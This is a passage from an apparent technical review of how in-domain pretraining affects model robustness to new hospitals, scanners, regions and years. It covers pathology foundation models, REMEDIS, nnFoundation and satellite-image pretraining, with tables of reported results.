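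CORAL and the adversarial method DANN, which make features from different hospitals more similar, used the same unlabeled images but scored 77.9% and 68.4%, below standard training. This fits the broad claim that pretraining matters more than the training objective. However, the pretraining data deliberately included images from the test hospital, a form of domain contamination. A hospital can also pretrain on its own archive before it adopts a model, but the result doesn't measure how well the model would perform at a hospital that contributed no images.

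*Connect Later* (2024) compared in-domain pretraining with randomly changing the stain colors of the labeled images, which takes much less compute. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training on Camelyon17 | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training from scratch | 89.3 | 65.2 |
| Standard training with stain changes | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| In-domain pretraining, then fine-tuning | 92.3 | 91.4 |
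| In-domain pretraining, then fine-tuning with stain changes | 98.5 | 94.9 |

Stain changes alone did nearly as well as pretraining at the new hospital and better at the familiar ones. So someone who knows how hospitals differ can get most of the benefit without unlabeled images. Combining the two added 3.5 points over pretraining alone. The study reused the same pretrained network, so the 91.4% in this table does not independently confirm the earlier result.

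The size of the gain depends on the baseline, which varies widely. Standard training on Camelyon17 scored 65.2% in this study, 70.3% in Koh and colleagues' and 82.0% with general image alterations. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the same kind of network from scratch, and it scored 96.6% on familiar hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% on two new ones. In the WILDS experiments, pretraining also reduced the standard deviation between runs at the new hospital from 7.4 points to 2.0.

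*Connect Later* also tested whether Shen and colleagues' theory of links explains where contrastive pretraining works. The theory requires α (the link between images of one class in different domains) and β (different classes in one domain) to exceed γ (different classes in different domains). On Camelyon17, the estimates were 0.160, 0.198 and 0.152, which meet the condition. On iWildCam, they were 0.116, 0.071 and 0.076, so β was below γ, and contrastive pretraining on ImageNet did little for accuracy there. The theory fits both cases, but the margins are narrow and there are only two data sets.

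### REMEDIS and six medical tasks

Azizi and colleagues tested in-domain pretraining on data that mostly did not come from the new hospital. Their method, REMEDIS, has three stages:

1. A network trains on Google's JFT images and their labels.
2. It continues with SimCLR on unlabeled medical images of the right kind, such as chest X-rays.
3. It fine-tunes on labeled images for one task.

The baseline skips the middle stage of training, which uses unlabeled medical images. For the pathology tasks, that stage used 50 million square patches from 29,018 slides covering 32 cancer types. For the eye task, it used 2.3 million photographs of the retina.

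The table shows scores before the models received any labels from the new setting. The skin task uses top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right condition is among the model's three best guesses. The other tasks use AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Labeled data, then new setting | Reference, JFT only | Reference, REMEDIS | Shifted, JFT only | Shifted, REMEDIS |
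|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US remote clinic, then Australian skin cancer clinics | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.755 | 0.763 |
| Swelling of the retina | Thailand, then Australia | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.718 | 0.731 |
| Chest X-ray findings | Two separate US collections | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer, then colorectal cancer in Austria | 0.916 | 0.954 | 0.791 | 0.876 |
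| Survival after colorectal cancer | Cases from 1984–2007, then 2008–2013 | 0.699 | 0.748 | 0.664 | 0.712 |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | UK, then US | 0.869 | 0.870 | 0.711 | 0.725 |

REMEDIS improved every score on shifted data, but the gains were small except on the two pathology tasks, where they were 0.085 and 0.048. In four of the six tasks, the shifted score rose more than the reference score, which suggests some added robustness rather than better classification alone. On the lymph-node task, the drop from the reference score to the shifted score shrank from 0.125 to 0.078. Every model still lost accuracy in the new setting, and the loss remained above 0.14 on skin conditions and mammograms.

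The larger practical benefit is that REMEDIS needs fewer labels from the new setting. When Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned the models again with labels from that setting, REMEDIS needed between 1.4% and 33.2% of the labels, depending on the task, to match a baseline that received all of them. They estimate that this saves between 193 and 2,878 hours of clinicians' time per task. In predicting survival, REMEDIS reached the top of the range of clinicians' performance with 1.0% of the labeled data from the new setting, compared with 9.9% for the JFT baseline and 47.1% for a baseline pretrained on ImageNet. The journal version, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging* (2023), gives the overall range as 1 to 33%.

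### What pathology models learn about the hospital

Pathology has since moved to much larger in-domain pretraining sets. Most models learn from unlabeled slides with DINOv2, and the slides often come from a single hospital system. According to *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026), Virchow2 was trained on 1.7 billion tiles from 3.1 million slides collected at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and UNI2-h on more than 200 million tiles from the Mass General Brigham hospitals.

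de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked whether such models represent the disease or the place where the slide came from. They took 2,000 tissue squares covering five cancer types from five medical centers, and embedded them with ten pathology models. For each square, they found its 50 nearest neighbors among the embeddings and computed

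robustness index = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same center)

with both counts summed over all squares. If a typical square has 30 neighbors with its cancer type and 40 from its center, the index is 0.75. An index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the center does.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1. The table lists some of the scores with slide counts from *DaX* (2026) and, for Virchow2, from the study of uncertainty.

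| Model | Slides in pretraining | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.74 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 350,000 | 0.93 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 1.2 |

The index rises with the number of slides, but these models also differ in network size, magnification and stains. Phikon-v2 scored below its predecessor, Phikon, which reached 0.84. The only model above 1 was trained on one cancer center's collection, so variety of institutions is unlikely to fully explain its lead.

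A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the medical center with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%. The center information affected errors in cancer classification. When a nearest-neighbor classifier mistook one cancer for another, de Jong and colleagues checked whether the neighbors that had voted for the wrong answer came from the same center as the misclassified square. About one in five would if center had no effect, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

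Later work reports the same weakness in more models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a comparison of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, in which no model was fully robust. Robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.692), but accuracy still fell across centers after both the stain colors and the features were corrected. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a study of identical slides scanned on different devices, in which neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data reliably predicted robustness. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, also found scanner bias. More training data seems to help with differences between centers on average, but it does not reliably make a model robust to a particular scanner.

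Embeddings that reveal which hospital an image came from do not necessarily harm a model. Shen and colleagues had already shown that a network can encode the domain and still transfer if domain and class occupy separate directions. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found that the scanner was easy to identify from the embeddings of every blood-cell model it tested, but how easily it could be identified was almost uncorrelated with the loss of accuracy on new data (−0.09). The danger is greatest when the scanner is linked to the diagnosis in the training data, for instance because one hospital sends mostly severe cases, since a classifier can then use the scanner to predict the diagnosis.

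Fine-tuning, like more pretraining of the same kind, can reduce the trace of scanners and stains. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* trains low-rank adapters on matched tiles, which show the same tissue under different scanners and stains, and this raised the robustness index of every backbone. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), switching scanners appears to shift all embeddings by about the same amount, but subtracting this shift removed only part of the difference. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumors, several pathology models performed well on new stains and scanners, especially after training on a few slides with varied stains.

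Pretraining on a wider range of images within the field also seems to help. *Deep Learning From Routine Histology Improves Risk Stratification for Biochemical Recurrence* (2026) compared a model pretrained only on prostate tissue with three broad pathology models at predicting which prostate cancers return after surgery. The broad models did better on patients from other institutions. Virchow2 was the most consistent, scoring 0.701, 0.663 and 0.671 on three outside groups, where 0.5 would be guessing. The study attributes this to the diversity of Virchow2's pretraining data, but that data set is also exceptionally large, so its size may have contributed.

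Pretraining does not help when the meaning of the label changes. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained classifiers on frozen features to tell two kinds of colon polyp apart, then applied them to lymph-node tumors. For four large pathology models, the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency grew from about 0.23 to between 0.44 and 0.49 as the number of polyp labels increased, because the classifiers became more confident in a distinction that did not apply to the tumors. Between Camelyon17 hospitals, where the definition of a tumor stays the same, additional labels usually narrowed this gap.

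### Three-dimensional scans

Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, applied in-domain pretraining to radiology on the largest scale so far. They collected 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes from 125 sources and pretrained a convolutional network and a transformer by masking. Before training, they removed 88,477 volumes that overlapped with the test data sets to guard against sample contamination.

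Their tests of robustness use segmentation, the task of marking which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belong to an organ or a tumor. The Dice score measures how well the model's marking A agrees with the expert's marking B:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the expert marks 100 voxels, the model marks 120, and 88 are marked by both, the Dice score is 2 × 88 / (100 + 120) = 0.80, or 80 Dice points. Harsy and colleagues fine-tuned each network on one data set and tested it on another with the same label definitions. The seven pairs of data sets involved new centers, scanners and countries, and covered the heart, pancreas, bladder, spine and brain. The reference score for training from scratch is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row.

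| Model | Pretraining | Reference | Shifted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | None | About 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| CURIA | 1 million CT and MRI images | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |
| Merlin | 15,000 CT volumes with text | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| nnFoundation, convolutional | 2.1 million volumes | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |

nnFoundation gained 4.5 Dice points under shift over training from scratch, and kept a share of its reference score that was 1.4 points higher. Most of the gain comes from better segmentation in general. With the same share kept as the network trained from scratch, nnFoundation would have scored 84.4 × 0.874 ≈ 73.8, which already accounts for 3.4 of the 4.5 points. Only about one point reflects a smaller loss under shift. The other pretrained models kept about the same share as the network without pretraining, and CURIA was much less accurate, although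 it reads a scan slice by slice and its features were not designed for this task.

The comparison may also slightly favor pretraining, because Harsy and colleagues shortened fine-tuning from 1,000 passes to 150 in these tests to limit overfitting. The shorter schedule lowers nnFoundation's score by less than 1%, but a network that starts from random weights has more to learn in the same time.

On pancreas scans, which have much coarser resolution in one direction, adapting the network to the scans' resolution mattered about as much as pretraining. A fixed network scored 56.5 from scratch and 61.8 with pretraining, while an adapted network scored 63.7 and 67.0. When the task was classifying whole scans, pretraining helped the transformer but made the convolutional network perform worse than training from scratch.

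Harsy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gains come from the number of scans, their diversity, the mix of scan types or the cleaning of the data. They didn't have the computing power to test this by repeating the pretraining on many altered collections.

### Which satellite images to pretrain on

In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment of that kind in remote sensing. They pretrained SatMAE, a masked-image model for satellite pictures, separately on each of seven data sets of 700,000 images. Six of the sets each covered one continent, and the seventh drew equally on all six. They then measured performance on several tasks with images from around the world, using fewer than 5,000 labeled examples. The table shows accuracy on FMoW's land-use classes, with a linear probe and with full fine-tuning, and R² (the share of variation explained)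 for estimating population density.

| Pretraining images | FMoW, linear probe (%) | FMoW, full fine-tuning (%) | Population density (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33 | 66 | 0.23 |
| North America | 32 | 63 | 0.22 |
| South America | 27 | 62 | 0.20 |
| Asia | 27 | 60 | 0.20 |
| All six continents | 23 | 54 | 0.17 |
| Oceania | 23 | 46 | 0.14 |
| Africa | 15 | 30 | 0.08 |
| No pretraining | 12 | 22 | 0.03 |

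Images from Europe alone beat the global mixture on every task. Matching the pretraining continent to the test continent didn't help much either. Europe's images beat the local ones in South America and Oceania, and local images beat Europe's only in North America. An equal mixture also scored slightly below the average of its six parts, which is worse than the dilution Nguyen and colleagues saw when they mixed web sources. When Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned on 700,000 labeled images instead, the differences shrank, but more than 10 points still separated the best pretraining set from the worst.

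To find out what made Europe's images useful, they added three published data sets and compared average performance with four measures of diversity. Variety of continents, biomes and land cover correlated only weakly with performance (0.42, 0.43 and 0.30). Spectral diversity correlated strongly, at 0.84. For each image and band, this measure sorts the pixel values into 100 bins and computes the entropy

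H = −Σ p_k · log(p_k)

where p_k is the share of pixels in bin k. A band with every pixel in one bin scores 0, and one spread evenly over ten bins scores about 2.3. Averaging over bands and then over images gives the data set's score, which was 2.46 for Europe, 2.30 for Asia, 2.13 for Oceania and 1.61 for Africa.

The score measures how complex each image is, not how much the images differ from each other, so its name is a little misleading. Because it is an average over single images, a data set of 700,000 copies of one detailed picture would score as high as that picture does. It makes sense that complexity would matter in masked pretraining, since a hidden patch of bare desert is easy to fill in and teaches the network little. But the correlation rests on only ten data sets, and some other trait common in Europe could produce it. An earlier study by Purohit and colleagues found that balanced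 mixtures often beat data from one region, so Europe's advantage may not carry over to other models.

Kaur and colleagues varied where the pretraining images came from, but they drew the labeled examples and the test images for each task from the same regions. Their experiment therefore shows which pretraining data produce good features, but not whether those features reduce the drop in performance when a model is applied to a new region or year.

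### New years and new countries

Results on those shifts come from the 2021 extension of WILDS and are less encouraging than the result on tissue slides. On FMoW, accuracy in the worst region was 34.8% without pretraining on unlabeled images and 36.3% after SwAV pretraining on unlabeled satellite images from the test years, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. A network trained with the true labels for those extra images reached 58.7%, so the images held much useful information that pretraining without labels didn't extract.

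In PovertyMap, another data set in the benchmark, a model uses seven-band images to estimate the wealth of areas in countries it has not trained on. The score is the correlation between estimated and actual wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. Pretraining on unlabeled images from the test countries lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.45, and the score in countries the model had trained on also fell, from 0.66 to 0.60.

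A likely reason for the contrast is that images from different hospitals differ mostly in color, which contrastive training teaches models to ignore. Satellite images from different countries and years differ in what buildings look like and how wealth appears from above, and altering an image's colors does not reproduce those differences.

### In-domain against general pretraining

Few studies test both kinds of pretraining on the same shift, and which does better depends on the images. For Camelyon17, Koyun trained a classifier on frozen features from one hospital and tested it on another, for all 20 ordered pairs of five hospitals. CLIP averaged an AUC of 0.849 at the new hospitals, and the pathology models averaged between 0.966 and 0.995. On wildlife camera images (iWildCam) and satellite images (FMoW), CLIP did better than the models pretrained on images from the same field. The figures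 for fine-tuned CLIP come from *Connect Later* for iWildCam and from Wortsman and colleagues for FMoW.

| Shift | Measure | General pretraining | In-domain pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospitals, Camelyon17 | AUROC | 0.849 (CLIP) | 0.966–0.995 (pathology models) |
| New cameras, iWildCam | Macro F1 | 42.8 (CLIP) | 29.0 (SwAV) |
| New years, FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 46.0% (CLIP) | 36.3% (SwAV) |

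None of these comparisons uses equal amounts of pretraining data. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, whereas the in-domain set for iWildCam had under a million images, from cameras other than those in the test. The CLIP networks were also much larger than those pretrained with SwAV. On iWildCam, in-domain pretraining did worse than standard training without it (32.2). In pathology, Virchow2 alone trained on more than four times as many tiles as CLIP had pairs, so the pathology models might owe part of their lead to the amount of data. CLIP is also a weak example of general pretraining for tissue images, since the ImageNet-pretrained DINO model in Singh and colleagues' tests beat it at the new hospital.

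The split may reflect what web images cover. The web has many pictures of animals and many taken from the air, but few of tissue slides, and in-domain data would add most in fields where web images are scarce. REMEDIS suggests that a team can use both sources. It started from 300 million web images and added medical ones, and the combination beat web images alone in all six new settings. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of medical images from the benefit of more pretraining. Doing so would require another control that continued pretraining on an equal number of ordinary photographs.
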